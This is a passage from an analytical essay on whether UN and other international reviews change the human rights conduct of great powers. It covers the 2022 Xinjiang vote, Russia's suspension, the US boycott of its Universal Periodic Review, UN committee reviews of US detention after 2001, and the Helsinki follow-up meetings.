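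The complaint about selection has some basis. None of the seven drafts in the 2004 table concerned a Western government, and Pakistan's delegate said in 1997 that sponsors of the China draft had discouraged him from raising other, worse situations. Brazil, which voted for China's motion in 2004, suggested replacing resolutions on individual countries with a global report on human rights.

Britain's delegate replied in 1997 that nothing could be more selective than discussing violations anywhere in the world except China. Citing poverty figures also does not rebut a charge of imprisoning dissidents. And China applies its principle inconsistently, since it has supported UN resolutions that single out Israel. Its argument supports reviewing every state, as the UPR does, better than it supports keeping one state's record off the agenda.

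### The vote on Xinjiang

In September 2021 Michelle Bachelet, then UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Council that her office was finalising an assessment of Xinjiang, the region in western China where the government had detained large numbers of Uyghurs and members of other mostly Muslim groups. She published the assessment almost a year later, shortly before midnight on 31 August 2022, the last day of her term. Her office found that abuses in Xinjiang might amount to crimes against humanity. Human Rights Watch (2022) said Beijing had tried hard to suppress the report.

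The Council had not commissioned the assessment, so its members needed to take a decision before acting on it. According to The Geneva Observer's *Refusal to discuss the human rights situation in China*, the draft decision from the United States and its allies merely took note of the assessment and scheduled a debate for the Council's fifty-second session. They placed the debate under a milder agenda item than the one for situations that require the Council's attention. They also offered to submit nothing further on China for two years to reassure wavering governments.

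On 6 October 2022 the Council rejected the draft by 19 votes to 17, with 11 abstentions. The vote was on the draft itself, so governments that opposed a debate had to do so openly. Sorted by UN regional group, the votes listed by Human Rights Voices were as follows.

| Regional group | For a debate | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Africa | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 3 | 8 | 2 |
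| Latin America and the Caribbean | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Eastern Europe | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Western Europe and others | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **17** | **19** | **11** |

Somalia was the only African state and the only Muslim-majority state to vote for a debate. Indonesia, Pakistan, Qatar, Senegal and the United Arab Emirates were among those that voted against. Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia and Mexico abstained. Ukraine also abstained but later declared its support, which narrowed the margin to 19–18 but did not change the result.

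Both sides lobbied intensively. The United States sent a senior delegation to Geneva, and one diplomat told The Geneva Observer that China had put "maximum pressure" on some countries. A Western ambassador pointed out that China was the largest trading partner of more than a hundred countries. But trade alone is a poor predictor of how states voted, since Germany, Japan and South Korea also trade heavily with China and voted for the debate. They are rich and have close ties to the United States, so they may be harder to punish. Three of the poorer states that voted for it, Honduras, the Marshall Islands and Paraguay, recognised Taiwan at the time, so they had no diplomatic relations with Beijing to protect.

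Some governments also had their own reasons to oppose debate. China's ambassador told reporters that other members understood that "tomorrow it could be them". A government with political prisoners might therefore oppose the debate even if it sold nothing to China. In 2004 Burkina Faso and Swaziland supported China's motion although both recognised Taiwan. Human Rights Watch noted that in 2022 no state endorsed China's claim that it was providing vocational training in Xinjiang, which suggests that many governments were protecting China, or themselves, without believing its account.

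Since then both sides have used joint statements, which need no majority. On 31 October 2022 Canada criticised China over Xinjiang on behalf of 50 states in a General Assembly committee, and Cuba defended it on behalf of 66. A year later Britain spoke for 51 states and Pakistan for 72. In October 2024, when the two-year pause would have expired, Australia spoke for only 15 and Pakistan for 80. The drop in critics may partly reflect how many governments Australia asked to sign, but the number of states defending China had grown each time.

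### Why Russia fared worse

Russia's experience shows that UN bodies can censure a great power. The former Commission on Human Rights adopted resolutions on Chechnya in 2000 and 2001 but rejected later drafts. On 7 April 2022, six weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, the General Assembly suspended Russia from the Human Rights Council by 93 votes to 24, with 58 abstentions. Suspension requires two thirds of the votes cast for or against. The 93 votes were 79% of that total, though they came from fewer than half of the UN's 193 members.

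On 7 October, the day after the Xinjiang vote, the Council voted to appoint a special rapporteur on Russia, an independent expert who reports on human rights in the country. The same 47 governments voted on both proposals.

| Proposal in October 2022 | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Debate on Xinjiang | 17 | 19 | 11 |
| Special rapporteur on Russia | 17 | 6 | 24 |

Both proposals received the same number of votes in favour. The results differed because thirteen governments that had voted to protect China, including Indonesia, Pakistan and Senegal, abstained on Russia. Russia's critics succeeded even though they sought a standing investigator, a much stronger measure than the single debate proposed on China.

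China's greater economic importance is one plausible reason why these thirteen governments were more willing to defend it. But Russia found plenty of defenders without China's trade in 2004, when it defeated the Chechnya draft by 23 votes to 12. The invasion probably drove many of them away. Governments that oppose outside interference could hardly present Russia as its victim while Russian troops occupied parts of a neighbouring country. Russia had also lost its seat by October, so it could no longer vote in its own defence or offer its vote in exchange for support.

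An invasion does not always have this effect. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003, and both were still voting on other countries' records in the Commission in April 2004. The comparison is imperfect, because the Assembly had no power to suspend a member until it created the Council in 2006. But it suggests that an invader with many allies may escape a penalty that a more isolated one does not. Russia's isolation also did not let its critics control its conduct. Russia refused to recognise the rapporteur's mandate and went on fighting in Ukraine.

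## What happens when a powerful state refuses to be reviewed

China fights proposals to single it out, but it attends its own Universal Periodic Review (UPR), as does Russia. Unlike either of them, the United States has skipped its own review.

### Two empty seats in Geneva

The first Trump administration left the Human Rights Council in June 2018, complaining of bias against Israel and of members with bad human rights records. It still sent a delegation to its UPR session in November 2020. Under President Biden, the United States regained a seat on the Council and held it until the end of 2024. In February 2025, President Trump ordered another withdrawal, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pulls out of UN human rights report after withdrawing from council*. The country no longer had a seat, so the order mainly ended its participation in the Council's work. US diplomats have not attended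 other countries' reviews since the last hours of the Biden administration.

In August 2025 the administration announced that it would also refuse its own review. According to The Hilltop, a student newspaper, the US mission in Geneva wrote to Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, that the United States would not take part in the session on 7 November. The United States sent no national report, and no US delegation appeared. The Council called on the United States to resume its cooperation, asked the Council's president to keep urging it to do so, and moved the review to 2026.

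The United States was absent again on 10 November 2026. The Council expressed regret at the "continued non-cooperation" and moved the review to its session of 18–29 January 2027, according to RTTNews' *US Declines To Take Part In UN Human Rights Review* (2026). Members adopted both decisions without a vote, so no government had to go on record for or against the United States.

US officials said in 2025 that taking part in the review would endorse the Council and overlook its failure to condemn the worst violators. They added that Venezuela, China and Sudan were in no position to lecture the United States. In 2026 the State Department called the Council an "irredeemable body" but did not respond to the allegations about the US record, according to CNA's *US skips UN human rights review, drawing criticism*.

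The argument that taking part implies endorsement is hard to reconcile with the 2020 review, which the same president's officials attended after he had left the Council over similar complaints. The complaint about the Council's members has more substance, since they include governments that imprison their critics. But it is a weaker objection to the UPR than to the Council's resolutions, because any UN member can question the state under review.

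### Why nobody reviewed the absent state

The General Assembly resolution that created the Council in 2006 says that the review must have the "full involvement of the country concerned". The Council's rules repeat this requirement, but UPR Info's *ISRAEL* pointed out in 2013 that nobody had defined "full involvement". The Council holds that a review cannot go ahead without national representatives, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UN body agrees to postpone review of U.S. rights record* (2026), though a lawyer could argue that giving the country a date, an invitation and a chance to reply is enough.

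Campaign groups had already sent nearly 200 submissions for the review, and other governments had listed questions on subjects such as abortion and the death penalty. But the reviewers had no national report, no one to answer them, and no government to support or note their recommendations. The Human Rights Committee, by contrast, can examine a state without a report, as it did with Suriname, because its experts can reach findings without the state's answers.

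Some UN insiders fear that reviewing a government in its absence would encourage others to stay away, leaving campaigners to present their evidence "in a vacuum", according to NPR's *U.S. boycotts U.N. human rights review for second year running* (2026). Even North Korea currently attends. But the current practice also rewards absence, because a government that stays away receives no recommendations. If the review went ahead without it, it would face criticism it could not answer. The insiders' fear makes sense only if governments attend mainly to give their own side or to avoid the embarrassment of having stopped a review.

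Some campaigners asked the Council to hold the review anyway, as did a group of US state and local officials. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and its allies asked Türk to present an update on the United States early in 2027. Human Rights Watch wanted him to do so at the Council's March session, with victims taking part in the discussion, according to Fakti's *UN postpones review of human rights in the US* (2026).

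Türk could write such a report without US consent, just as his predecessor published her assessment of Xinjiang without China's. Diplomats doubted he would brief the Council soon, because few governments want to confront Washington. One diplomat quoted by CNA said the plan was to "leave the door open" and hope the Americans return in two years, around the next presidential election.

The Council can take stronger action. Its 2007 rules allow it to address "persistent non-cooperation" after it has tried to persuade a state, which could lead to diplomatic sanctions, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Human Rights Council* (2013). The rules do not define how many absences count as persistent, and the Council's November 2026 decision used the word "continued" instead. After the first absence, the Council had said it would consider appropriate action if the United States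 kept refusing, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Skips UN Periodic Rights Review* (2025). A year later, it responded by setting another date.

### Israel's absence in 2013

Israel suspended its cooperation with the Council in May 2012 (ISHR, 2013). It sent no national report and missed its session on 29 January 2013. The Council gave it until that year's October and November session, and Council president Remigiusz Henczel said the decision would be "a precedent" for similar cases, according to UN News' *In face of non-cooperation, UN calls on Israel to take part*.

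At the time, the US ambassador, Eileen Chamberlain Donahoe, urged Israel to attend and warned that its absence would damage the whole procedure, according to UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the UN. Pakistan raised the rule on persistent non-cooperation and wanted an earlier decision, but the United States and other governments preferred to wait for the day of the session, according to CRIN, a children's rights network. The United States later benefited from the patience it had supported for its ally. In November 2025 Cuba told the Council that the decision on the United States followed the Israeli precedent, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations (2025).

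Egypt's delegate warned in 2013 that a "soft" approach would leave "a wide-open door" to more refusals, as TRANSCEND Media Service's *Israel Boycotts UN Human Rights Council* reports. UPR Info's *Non-cooperation with the UPR* raised the same objection. Their prediction looked wrong for more than a decade. Israel attended in October 2013 and again in 2018 and 2023, according to Human Rights First (2025), and no other state missed its session until the United States did.

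But friendly governments, rather than patience, may have brought Israel back. They had lobbied it to return, and it needed their support at the UN. In December 2013 the Western group of states in Geneva also admitted Israel as a member, which it had long wanted. It is harder to think of a government with that kind of influence over the United States, or of anything the Council could offer the United States.

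Reports differ on whether the United States was the first state to refuse its review. Dawn's *US snubs UN meeting on its rights record* (2025) called it the second country to boycott, while Human Rights Watch wrote that no other state had gone unreviewed. Both are right, because Israel also boycotted its review but was reviewed later.

| What counts as a refusal | First state |
|---|---|
| Sending no national report | Cape Verde in 2008, although it attended its session |
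| Missing the scheduled session | Israel in January 2013 |
| Missing the rescheduled session as well | United States in November 2026 |
| Going a full cycle without a review | United States, if it also stays away in January 2027 |

The January session is the last of the current cycle.

A weaker state, Nicaragua, has also stopped cooperating with its review. It attended the session in November 2024 but then refused to respond to the recommendations or take part in adopting the outcome. The Council has postponed the adoption three times, according to *Human Rights Council must urgently address persistent non-cooperation with the UPR* (2026), a joint statement by campaign groups that ISHR published. The UPR has no penalty for any state that refuses. Since Nicaragua got the same treatment, American power cannot be the whole reason for the delays.

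### Great powers that defied courts

Other great powers have refused to accept the authority of courts and tribunals. Unlike peer reviewers, judges can rule in a state's absence, and a government that defies their ruling breaks a legal obligation. Refusal should therefore have more serious consequences.

In 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice for mining its harbours and arming the Contras, a rebel force. The United States argued that the court could not hear the case, lost, and withdrew from the proceedings in January 1985. That October it gave notice that it would no longer accept the court's general jurisdiction. The judges continued without it and ruled in June 1986 that the United States had broken international law and owed compensation.

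In 1986, the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply with the International Court of Justice's judgment in Nicaragua's favor, and Congress approved another $100 million for the Contras. Congress stopped military aid in 1988, but by then the Iran–Contra scandal had exposed secret funding for the rebels, so it is hard to credit the judgment for the cutoff. Nicaragua dropped its claim for compensation in 1991, after an election brought in a government friendlier to Washington. The United States continued to use the court, bringing a case against Italy in 1987.

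China refused to take part when the Philippines began arbitration against it in 2013 under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. But it cared enough about the case to publish a paper arguing that the tribunal had no jurisdiction. In July 2016 the tribunal ruled that China's claim to historic rights over most of the South China Sea had no legal basis.

China called the award "null and void", kept the artificial islands it had built, and later used its coastguard to obstruct Philippine ships. It made one apparent concession in October 2016, when it let Filipino fishermen return to Scarborough Shoal, where the tribunal had found that China was unlawfully keeping them out. But this followed a visit to Beijing by the new Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, who had played down the award, so China may have been rewarding him for not pressing the case. China has remained a party to the convention.

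After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the European Court of Human Rights, took away the Russian delegates' votes. Russia stopped paying its contributions to the organisation in 2017. In 2019, faced with the threat of losing a large member, the assembly restored the delegation's rights, although Russia still held Crimea.

The invasion in February 2022 ended that tolerance. The Council of Europe suspended Russia the next day. On 15 March Russia announced that it was leaving, and the organisation expelled it a day later. The court still rules on Russian conduct that took place up to 16 September 2022, when Russia stopped being bound by the human rights convention. In July 2025 it held Russia responsible for widespread abuses in Ukraine and for the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, a ruling the Kremlin dismissed.

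None of the three states fully obeyed the ruling against it, but each still took part in some form of outside scrutiny. Russia attended its UPR in 2023, the year after it rejected a court that could order it to pay victims. All three disputes involved armed force or contested territory, so we cannot tell from them whether the states defied the rulings because they were powerful or because the rulings concerned security.

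### What leaving costs

*Exit from International Organizations* (2025), by the political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas, examines withdrawals and suspensions across 198 states and 534 organisations over more than a century. It finds that leaving usually damages a state's reputation and its cooperation with others. It also finds that governments use exit, or the threat of it, to bargain for changes in an organisation, much as Russia did between 2017 and 2019.

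Averell Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* found that when a state withdraws from a treaty, the remaining members become less willing to join other treaties with it. This fits Downs and Jones's argument that a state has several reputations.

These results may not apply to the United States and the UPR, for three reasons. First, as in the studies of shaming, an average across all states could hide much milder consequences for the five great powers. Second, governments that expect severe consequences for leaving mostly stay, so the consequences researchers observe may differ from those that keep other governments in. Third, the United States missed a meeting whose recommendations are not binding, rather than leaving the UN or a treaty, and its partners lost little by its absence.

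Powerful states plausibly face milder consequences for leaving an organisation because it wants them back. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, readmitted the United States in 2003 and again in 2023 after earlier withdrawals. A small state that left might also be welcome to return, but its absence would reduce the budget less. A state that expects an easy return risks less by leaving.

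Even if a great power loses little by leaving an institution, the institution may suffer. In an earlier study, *Hello, Goodbye* (2019), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that one state's withdrawal can lead others to withdraw. This gives some support to a warning by Eric Tistounet, the Council's first secretary, in an Associated Press report published by the Los Angeles Times, that the US absence could affect the credibility of the whole review system. There is little sign so far that other states are following the United States out of the UPR. The campaign groups' statement of October 2026 named only the United States and Nicaragua as refusing to cooperate, and Nicaragua had stopped cooperating before the United States did.

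### Fear of criticism or lack of consequences

Critics of the boycott often say it shows how much the review hurts. Cuba's delegate told the Council in 2025 that the US government was afraid of the result. Phil Lynch, director of ISHR, asked "What has Washington got to hide?" in ISHR's *US skipping mandatory review requires immediate response from UN Human Rights Council* (2026). Others see the boycott as proof that a state can refuse review with few consequences. Both claims could be true, but a refusal alone is weak evidence for either.

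Suppose a government attends a review only if staying away would embarrass it more. It will stay away if attending would cause 30 units of embarrassment and staying away 20, but also if the figures are 3 and 2. An observer who sees only its absence can't tell whether both options would hurt the government or neither would matter much.

To tell whether a government is avoiding criticism or holds the Council in contempt, we have to look at what else it did. China sent ministers across three continents to stop a resolution, which suggests that it expected the resolution to hurt. The United States sent a letter and also stopped attending other countries' reviews, where it could have criticised China and other rivals without being criticised itself. A government that only wanted to escape criticism would have had good reason to keep attending. Its absence looks more like general contempt for the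 Council, and it fits the administration's decision to leave the World Health Organization.

The first Trump administration's attendance in 2020 supports the same conclusion. It heard many hostile recommendations, and no serious harm followed. The criticism might have hurt more in 2025 and 2026, after large-scale deportations and deadly US strikes on boats that the administration said were carrying drugs. But Americans had already heard about both from their own press and courts, so a few hours of criticism in Geneva would have told them little.

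There is better evidence that refusing had few consequences for the United States. Michael Posner, who directs a human rights centre at New York University, acknowledged in The Hilltop that there were no direct consequences, although he thought the refusal set a dangerous precedent. At the 2025 meeting, China called the draft decision too weak because it did not explicitly urge the United States to submit a report, but still joined the consensus. According to CNA, the Council as a whole has never directly criticised the US record, although experts it appointed have. The same administration does not object to every peer review. It went through its evaluation by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 2026, and FATF can penalise members that refuse.

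A US return to the UPR would not settle whether peer pressure works on great powers. If the United States returns after the 2028 election, the cause will probably be the voters more than the Council, as it was when the US answers changed in 2021.

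## UN reviews of US detention and interrogation after 2001

Two UN treaty bodies examined how the United States detained and interrogated terrorism suspects after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Committee against Torture, which monitors the Convention against Torture, did so in 2006 and 2014, and the Human Rights Committee did so in 2006, 2014 and 2023. US conduct changed a great deal over those years, so the case is a rare chance to study whether reviewers helped change a great power's conduct on a security matter.

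### The 2006 reviews

By the time the Committee against Torture met the US delegation in May 2006, the press had reported that the CIA was holding prisoners at secret sites abroad, but the government had not admitted it. The committee's experts asked about the sites, about interrogation methods and about sending suspects to countries that might torture them. According to UN Geneva (2006), John Bellinger, the State Department's legal adviser, answered the question on secret sites by saying that every part of the government had to obey the law. Another delegate said that the allegations of abuse concerned a tiny percentage of prisoners, and that al-Qaida trained its members to allege torture. The delegation cited over 600 investigations and said that more than 250 people had been held accountable.

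The UN Committee against Torture regretted this "no comment" policy in its *Conclusions and recommendations of the Committee against Torture* (2006). It told the United States to disclose any secret sites, to hold nobody in them, and to register every prisoner it held abroad. It listed methods to abandon, including waterboarding (simulated drowning), sexual humiliation and the use of dogs to frighten prisoners. It also called on the United States to close the detention centre at Guantánamo Bay, a US naval base in Cuba, and to investigate any senior officials who had authorised or tolerated torture.

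In July the UN Human Rights Committee's experts raised many of the same subjects. According to *Concluding observations of the Human Rights Committee* (2006), the United States supplied material on its conduct abroad only "out of courtesy" and refused to address some serious allegations. The committee told the United States to stop secret detention immediately and give the Red Cross prompt access to prisoners. Congress had recently limited military interrogators to the methods in an army manual, but the committee noted that the CIA and its contractors might still be free to use harsher ones. It wanted one set of rules for every agency.

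### The later reviews

By 2014 President Obama had ended the CIA programme, and the US delegation no longer defended it, telling the Committee against Torture that "we crossed the line". The ACLU, which quoted this admission, still found the delegation's answers incomplete and defensive, and the dispute was now about who should be held accountable for the abuse.

John Durham, a federal prosecutor, had reviewed the treatment of 101 people in US custody and fully investigated two deaths, but the Justice Department closed both cases in 2012 without charges. The UN Committee against Torture objected in its *Concluding observations on the combined third to fifth periodic reports* (2014) that some former CIA prisoners said nobody had interviewed them. The US delegation could not describe Durham's methods, though it could point to convictions of contractors for killing prisoners in Afghanistan.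 The US government's *One-Year Follow-up Response of the United States of America* (2016) added that more than 70 investigations of abuse by soldiers there had led to courts-martial. None of these cases reached the officials who had designed or approved the CIA programme.

The United States gave the UN Human Rights Committee similar answers in March 2014. The committee's *Concluding observations on the fifth periodic report* (2023) still asked for prosecutions of people in command and an inquiry into those who had supplied "legal pretexts". The United States kept attending reviews for 17 years without doing what the reviewers most wanted on this subject.

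The US government did loosen its restrictions on visits to Guantánamo. In 2014 it would let the UN's torture investigator visit only if he held no private meetings with prisoners. In early 2023 it allowed a visit by the UN expert on human rights and counter-terrorism, which the Human Rights Committee welcomed. By then few prisoners remained and the CIA programme had been closed for 14 years, so a visitor could discover little that was still useful to an enemy.

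### Two legal defences

Many of the disputes were about whether the treaties applied at all. The first US defence was that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights did not apply abroad. The Covenant obliges a state to protect people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The United States reads this as two conditions, so the Covenant protects a prisoner in Virginia but not one in Kabul. The Human Rights Committee thinks it protects anyone under a state's jurisdiction, wherever they are, and the International Court of Justice agrees. The US reading follows the text closely, but one expert objected that if every state adopted it, nobody's rights would be protected, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Reviews the Report of the United States* (2014).

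The Convention against Torture obliges a state to prevent torture and other cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment "in any territory under its jurisdiction". In 2006 the United States interpreted this phrase to mean its own sovereign territory. That interpretation would exclude Guantánamo, which the United States controls but which belongs to Cuba.

Justice Department lawyers also argued that the Convention's duty to prevent cruelty short of torture did not cover foreigners held abroad. When the United States ratified the Convention, it accepted this duty only for treatment its Constitution already forbade, and the lawyers reasoned that the Constitution did not protect foreigners held abroad.

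The second defence was that the law of armed conflict displaces human rights treaties in wartime because it is the more specific body of law (*lex specialis*). Bellinger said the United States had stated this view at the end of the negotiations on the Convention and that no country had objected. He also said that both bodies of law forbid torture. The defence mainly affected detention. The law of armed conflict lets a state hold enemy fighters without charge until the fighting ends, while the Committee against Torture considers indefinite detention without charge in itself a violation of the Convention. If the law of armed conflict displaced the Convention, the committee had no legal basis for telling the United States to close Guantánamo.

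The two sides also disagreed about whose interpretation would prevail. One expert said the committee's would, and the delegation rejected this three days later, according to UN Geneva's *Committee against Torture Hears Response of the United States* (2006).

### What changed in 2014

In November 2014 the United States gave up much of both defences in relation to the Convention against Torture. Its delegation said that the treaty continues to apply in wartime and that duties tied to territory extend to all places the country "controls as a governmental authority". These places include Guantánamo and US-registered ships and aircraft. The delegation acknowledged that this was "in contrast to positions previously taken by the US government" (quoted in Amnesty International, 2023).

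The new position still fell short of the committee's. If the CIA held a prisoner in a house it rented and controlled in an allied country, the United States could argue that it had no treaty duty to prevent cruelty short of torture there, because the ally still governed the area. The committee would apply the Convention because the CIA had effective control of the prisoner. US law had banned such cruelty everywhere since 2005, so the difference mattered less in practice than it would have in 2002. The change did not free anyone from Guantánamo, because the government continued to claim the right to hold enemy fighters until the end of hostilities.

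There is good evidence that the review contributed to this change. In its follow-up response, the US government said that senior lawyers from across the government had considered the committee's questions while preparing for the session, and that this process led to the new positions. The new positions are an example of the third step in the force of a review, a change in law or policy.

But the Human Rights Committee had asked the same administration much the same question eight months earlier, and the delegation kept to the old reading of the Covenant, which the United States still held in 2023. This is probably because the Covenant covers more of what the United States was still doing abroad, including surveillance and drone strikes. The Convention mostly concerned a programme Obama had already ended, so accepting its reach restricted current operations much less.

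### Changes in conduct and their causes

The timeline sets the reviews beside the main changes in US law and conduct.

| Date | Event | Most likely immediate cause |
|---|---|---|
| December 2005 | Detainee Treatment Act bans cruel treatment of prisoners anywhere | Press leaks and Congress |
| May 2006 | **Committee against Torture review** | – |
| June 2006 | *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* extends basic Geneva protections to al-Qaida prisoners | Supreme Court |
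| July 2006 | **Human Rights Committee review** | – |
| September 2006 | President Bush moves 14 prisoners from CIA sites to Guantánamo | Supreme Court, press leaks and host countries |
| January 2009 | Executive order limits all agencies to the army manual and closes CIA prisons | Election |
| March 2014 | **Human Rights Committee review** | – |
| November 2014 | **Committee against Torture review**, with new US legal positions | UN review, within a sympathetic administration |
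| December 2014 | Senate committee publishes a summary of its report on the CIA programme | Congress |
| November 2015 | Statute limits all agencies to the army manual | Congress |
| October 2023 | **Human Rights Committee review** | – |

The Detainee Treatment Act preceded the 2006 reviews, so they could not have caused it. Photographs of US soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq had reached the press in April 2004, and in October 2005 the Senate backed the ban by 90 votes to 9. The Convention still had some influence, because Congress based its ban on the Convention's category of "cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment", in the form the United States had accepted.

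The Supreme Court decided *Hamdan* six weeks after the Committee against Torture adopted its findings, but it had heard the case in March, before the committee met. The ruling rested on US military law and the Geneva Conventions, which forbid cruel treatment of prisoners. It also exposed CIA interrogators to possible prosecution in the United States.

The transfers of September 2006 are the most plausible effect of the reviews, since both committees had just demanded an end to secret detention. But Bush explained the move by citing *Hamdan* and his plan to try the prisoners before military commissions. The *Washington Post* had also exposed the secret sites in November 2005, which made them harder for host governments to tolerate. Despite the committees' demands, Bush kept the programme available, and the CIA took in another prisoner in 2007.

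In 2006, the Human Rights Committee asked the United States to adopt one set of interrogation rules for all agencies. Congress passed a bill to that effect in early 2008, but Bush vetoed it. Obama made the change by executive order in January 2009. The proposal therefore had support at home, and it succeeded when the president changed.

A review can easily appear to have brought about something that was already expected, as happened with the Senate report. US delegates told the Committee against Torture that the findings would come out shortly, according to the UN committee's *Summary record of the 1264th meeting* (2014). On 20 November 2014 the UN committee called for the report's prompt release, and the Senate committee published the summary less than three weeks later. The full report remained secret, and the Human Rights Committee was still asking for it in 2023.

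The 2015 statute mattered because a later president could have cancelled Obama's order without Congress. Senators from both parties sponsored the limit on interrogation methods after the report came out, and the Senate approved it 78 to 21. Donald Trump promised in his 2016 campaign to bring back waterboarding, but by then he would have needed Congress to change the law.

In 2014 the US delegation credited the media, the courts and Congress with working to correct the mistake, and the dates support its account. The delegation had an interest in praising American democracy, but it also had a reason to flatter the committee it was addressing, yet it gave the committee no credit.

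### Guantánamo's population

Results are easiest to count for the recommendation to close Guantánamo. The exact figures for January 2009 and November 2015 come from the U.S. government, and the rest come from Pentagon statements and press counts.

| Date | Prisoners |
|---|---:|
| January 2004 | about 660 |
| January 2005 | about 550 |
| January 2006 | about 500 |
| January 2007 | about 395 |
| January 2008 | about 275 |
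| January 2009 | 242 |
| January 2011 | about 173 |
| January 2013 | 166 |
| January 2014 | 155 |
| January 2015 | 127 |
| November 2015 | 107 |
| January 2017 | 41 |
| January 2021 | 40 |
| January 2025 | 15 |

The number of prisoners at Guantánamo fell faster in 2006 and 2007, after both committees had criticised the prison, than in 2005. The reviews may have contributed, but allies were pressing for closure in the same months. German chancellor Angela Merkel had criticised the prison in January 2006, and Britain's attorney general called for its closure that May. Allies also had leverage that the committees lacked, because the United States needed other governments to take the prisoners. Lawyers were meanwhile challenging the detentions in US courts, and in 2008 the Supreme Court confirmed that prisoners had a constitutional right to challenge their detention.

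Later changes at Guantánamo followed domestic politics. Obama ordered the prison to close within a year, but Congress barred him from moving prisoners to the US mainland and made transfers abroad harder. One prisoner left during Trump's first term, and 25 left under Biden. The committees' request was the same throughout, so it cannot explain these differences.

### Sikkink's reading and the replies

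Kathryn Sikkink, who helped develop the boomerang and spiral models, thinks international law affected US officials even while they were breaking it. In *The Justice Cascade* (2011), she linked their behaviour to the worldwide spread of criminal trials for human rights abuses. Officials feared prosecution and sought legal opinions to protect themselves. The risk was real, since in 2009 an Italian court convicted 23 Americans in their absence for kidnapping a Muslim cleric in Milan and sending him to Egypt, where he said he was tortured.

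The legal opinions complicate this reading because they made the abuse easier. An interrogator who holds a Justice Department memo approving waterboarding has less to fear, so the threat of prosecution may have led officials to seek legal cover before it changed how they treated detainees. The fear should also have faded once Durham closed his cases. Ryder McKeown was more pessimistic in *Norm Regress* (2009), arguing that US attempts to redefine torture had weakened the ban itself.

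Jack Goldsmith, the sceptic of international law, gives other countries a smaller role in his explanation. He ran the Justice Department office that had written the opinions, and in 2004 he withdrew the most notorious of them. In *Power and Constraint* (2012), he credited judges, journalists, legislators, government lawyers and campaign groups with restraining the president. Like Sikkink, he has also described officials' fear of prosecution. Both accounts can explain the changes of 2004 to 2009 without the UN committees, whose findings put nobody at risk of prison.

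### Does international law change American opinion?

A review might also work by turning voters against torture. Geoffrey Wallace (2013) tested a related idea in *International Law and Public Attitudes Toward Torture*, a survey experiment that varied what Americans learned about international agreements on torture. He found that legal commitments reduced support for torture.

Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg (2016) got a different result in *International Law, Constitutional Law, and Public Support for Torture*. A bare majority of respondents who heard no legal argument supported torture. Telling others that it violated international law or the US Constitution did not reduce support by a statistically significant amount. The two experiments used different questions and samples, so the second does not refute the first, but together they suggest that any effect is fragile. Both tested appeals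 to binding law, and there is little reason to expect a larger effect from a non-binding committee recommendation that few Americans hear about.

Public opinion may not have been decisive. If about half of Americans accepted torture, voters were not forcing the Senate to restrict it, which it did by 90 votes to 9. John McCain, who led the campaign for both the 2005 and the 2015 limits, had been tortured as a prisoner of war in Vietnam. Military lawyers, judges and senators like McCain seem to have mattered more than the average voter.

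### Reporting in 2025 and 2026

The United States is boycotting the Universal Periodic Review (UPR), but treaties it ratified still require it to report to the treaty bodies. It attended its most recent Human Rights Committee session in October 2023, when its delegation pledged to do more for civil and political rights, according to UN Geneva (2023). The next administration had few committee requests to refuse. The committee asked for one follow-up report by 3 November 2026, on abortion and maternal deaths, freedom of assembly, and voting rights, but not on detention. It will send new questions in 2029 and plans to meet the delegation in 2031.

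The Committee against Torture asked for its next US report by 28 November 2018 but did not review the country again in the decade after 2014. The United States had reported late before. It submitted its report for the 2006 torture review more than three years late, and its report for the Human Rights Committee review that year seven years late. Refusing to attend a review would be clearer evidence that it had broken with past practice. Refusal would also protect the government less than its absence from the UPR does, because the Human Rights Committee can review a country without its delegation present.

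## The Helsinki follow-up meetings and Soviet human rights conduct

American courts, journalists and legislators can explain most of the changes in US detention. When the Soviet Union signed the Helsinki Final Act in 1975 and agreed to discuss its conduct at follow-up meetings, it had no independent courts, free press or elected opposition. By 1989 it had released most of the people it had imprisoned for dissent and was letting Jews emigrate in record numbers. Historians disagree about how much the meetings contributed.

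### The bargain of 1975

Soviet leaders had been proposing a European security conference since 1954. They wanted other governments to accept the borders that resulted from the Second World War, and with them Soviet dominance of Eastern Europe. Hechenblaikner and Brait write in *Freedom and Security* that Western governments responded cautiously and insisted on discussing human rights too.

The Final Act gave each side part of what it wanted. Its ten principles included the inviolability of frontiers, although states could still change their borders by agreement. The seventh principle committed all 35 signatories to respect human rights. A section known as Basket III covered family reunification, travel and the flow of information.

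The sixth principle of the Helsinki Final Act barred intervention in a state's internal affairs, and the signatories interpreted it differently from the start. At the signing, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev stressed that no country could dictate another's domestic affairs, while US President Gerald Ford and Swedish Prime Minister Olof Palme stressed human rights. The Act was not legally binding, and the follow-up meetings were the only means of enforcing it.

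All decisions required consensus, so the Soviet delegation could keep any criticism of its government out of a closing document. But under the rules that governments agreed in 1977, a meeting also could not end until everyone had adopted a closing document and set a date for the next meeting. Any government could therefore hold out for something it wanted.

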